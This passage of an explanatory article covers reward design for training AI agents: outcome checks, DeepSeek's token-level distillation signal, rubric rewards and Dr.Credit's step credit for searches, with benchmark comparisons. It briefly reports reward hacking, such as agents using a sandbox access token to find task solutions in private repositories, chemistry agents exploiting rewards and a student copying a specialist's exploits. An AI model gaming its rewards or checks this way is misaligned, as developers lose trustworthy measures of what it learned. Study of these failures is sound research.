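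These experts may have had little need for step rewards. Early in training, the knowledge-work model solved 90.7% of its tasks at least once in 32 attempts, so few groups of attempts lacked a success. The tool-use expert made 128 attempts per task. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 128 attempts has a 72% chance of containing at least one success, compared with 8% for a group of eight. With enough computing power, a developer can use larger groups to get some of the signal that researchers running smaller experiments try to get from step scores.

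Developers still had to protect outcome checks from cheating. An access token in the sandboxes initially gave agents access to the developers' private repositories, where the agents could find solutions to their tasks.

### DeepSeek's signal for every token

DeepSeek still uses rules and tests for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has stopped using reward models that output only a number. The policy now judges attempts against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains this ability along with the policy's other abilities. The developers call the scores highly robust but give no error rate. A judge built from the policy may share the policy's blind spots, as Choudhury's extra PRMs seem to have done.

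This training produces more than ten specialist models. DeepSeek then combines their abilities in a single model through on-policy distillation. The single model, called the student, attempts tasks itself, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the specialists on the text it has produced. In a common, simplified version of the method, the advantage of each token is

log(π_E / π_θ)

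where π_E is the specialist's probability for the token and π_θ is the student's. Suppose one token decides which item the agent ticks. If the student ticks a mug with probability 0.2 and the specialist would do so with probability 0.02, the advantage is −2.3. If the student ticks the bottle with probability 0.5 and the specialist with probability 0.9, it is +0.6. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, which makes training more stable.

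Like a PRM's scores, this signal is dense and comes from a learned model. Its formula also resembles iStar's step reward. DeepSeek therefore trains on learned feedback at every token, although it doesn't describe a PRM.

The signal is harder to exploit than a PRM's score because it disappears once the student matches the specialist. The student can't keep raising its reward by repeating an action to which the specialist assigns high probability. However, it may copy any exploit the specialist learned from its own outcome reward.

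### Grading a report against written criteria

A list of criteria written for one task is called a rubric. Rubrics are useful when many different results would be acceptable, as with a research report. A model scores the result on each criterion, and the rubric reward is the weighted average

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ, summed over the criteria

where sₖ is the score for criterion k, between 0 and 1, and wₖ is its weight. Suppose an agent has to explain why cod stocks off Newfoundland collapsed. One criterion might ask for the date of the fishing ban, another for evidence of overfishing, and a third, with half the weight of the others, for a comparison with natural causes. If the report scores 1, 0.5 and 0 on these, its reward is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6.

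DR Tulu is an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, trained with GRPO on rubric rewards. Its developers revised the rubrics during training, using retrieved evidence and the policy's own attempts. Like retraining a PRM, this lets the scoring respond to weaknesses that appear only as the policy changes. But the judge still scores only the finished report, so the problem of assigning credit to individual steps remains.

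Rubrics can also be incomplete. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, argue that a model that writes criteria for an existing question may miss part of what a good answer needs. They work in the opposite direction, first collecting evidence on a topic and arranging it in a tree of sub-questions, then writing both the question and the criteria from that tree. Their reward, which follows earlier research agents such as DR Tulu in adding other terms to the rubric, is

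0.5 · (rubric) + 0.2 · (format) + 0.2 · (citations) + 0.1 · (use of search)

Their 8-billion-parameter agent performed about as well as DR Tulu after roughly 750 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning. Zhu, Wei and colleagues say that DR Tulu needed about 13 times as many, or close to 10,000. The difference suggests that better criteria can make outcome rewards more efficient without step scores, though the two agents also trained on different questions and used different search tools. The last term in the formula rewards how the agent works, as did the rewards that the chemistry agents exploited, but it makes up only a tenth of the total.

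### Turning criteria into credit for single searches

A rubric can also provide step rewards. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dr.Credit*, score every search and every page visit by how much new support it provides for the criteria. Their method works as follows:

1. For each criterion, a judge keeps a list of the supporting facts that the attempt has found so far.
2. When the agent opens a page, the judge gives it 0 points for a criterion if the page adds nothing, 0.2 if it adds partial support and 0.5 if it adds valuable evidence. The sum over all criteria is the visit's credit, up to a maximum of 1.
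3. A search gets the credit of the pages it led to, plus 0.1 for each criterion supported by a short extract from a result the agent didn't open. The total again stops at 1.
4. The training program normalises the credits over all searches and visits in the group and adds them to the outcome advantage. The final report gets only the outcome advantage.

In the cod example, opening a page with valuable evidence of overfishing and partial evidence of natural causes would earn 0.7, and opening it again would earn nothing. Because normalisation subtracts the average credit, a step with no credit usually has a negative step advantage, which discourages padding the attempt.

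Zhu, Wang and colleagues compared agents built on the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. The scores are averages over four research benchmarks, out of 100.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 37.6 |
| After imitating 1,505 example attempts | 52.4 |
| DeepRubric | 55.2 |
| DR Tulu | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with outcome reward only | 58.2 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with outcome reward and step credit | 61.7 |

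The last two agents had the same starting point, questions, outcome reward and number of updates, so the 3.5-point difference between them isolates the effect of the step credit. The agent with step credit was ahead on all four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks use different judge models from the one used in training, so the gain is less likely to have come from exploiting the training judge. The comparison appears to rest on one run per agent, and a language model graded every benchmark.

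Most of the gain from the step credit depends on the list of facts already found. When the judge scored each page without the list, the average on three of the benchmarks fell by 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 when the researchers removed the step credit altogether. Removing the outcome advantage from the searches and visits lowered the average by 2.3 points.

The agent's attempts shortened from 13.2 turns over the first 40 updates to 7.8 over the last 40, whereas the trailer-editing agent learned to search endlessly. The shorter attempts cut total training time from 75.1 to 64.0 hours, despite about 29 extra judging tasks per attempt. Some of the judging ran on separate machines, so training may not have used less computation overall.

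Dr.Credit may also be harder to mislead than a PRM that reads the policy's reasoning, because it scores what the tools return, so an agent can't earn credit by writing that a search was useful. This protection is weaker for the refund task, where the agent's own actions change the pages it sees. Searching and reading, by contrast, leave the websites unchanged. The experiment therefore supports step rewards for gathering information more than for submitting forms or changing accounts.

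### Adopted methods and missing experiments

Dr.Credit comes partly from researchers at Alibaba, a large developer of language models. That indicates some interest in step rewards within the company, but not that it uses them in its main models. The developers of the models in the earlier table mostly describe the rewards they adopted and seldom the ones they tried and dropped. *DeepSeek-R1* was unusual in devoting a section to unsuccessful attempts. Without such accounts, outsiders cannot tell whether a company tested step rewards and found them harmful or never needed them.

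Developers may have used step rewards even if their report doesn't mention them. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions specialist training with "domain-specific prompts and reward signals", which could cover many designs. *K2-Horizon* notes that even companies that release a model's weights rarely disclose the decisions behind it.

The controlled comparisons of learned step rewards are also much smaller in scale than current training. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for agents using a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and contexts of up to a million tokens.

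OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish very little about the rewards they use to train agents. The documents they release with new models mostly cover capabilities and safety tests. Their agents are among the strongest available, so the public record leaves out much of the training that would best show whether learned step rewards work at scale.
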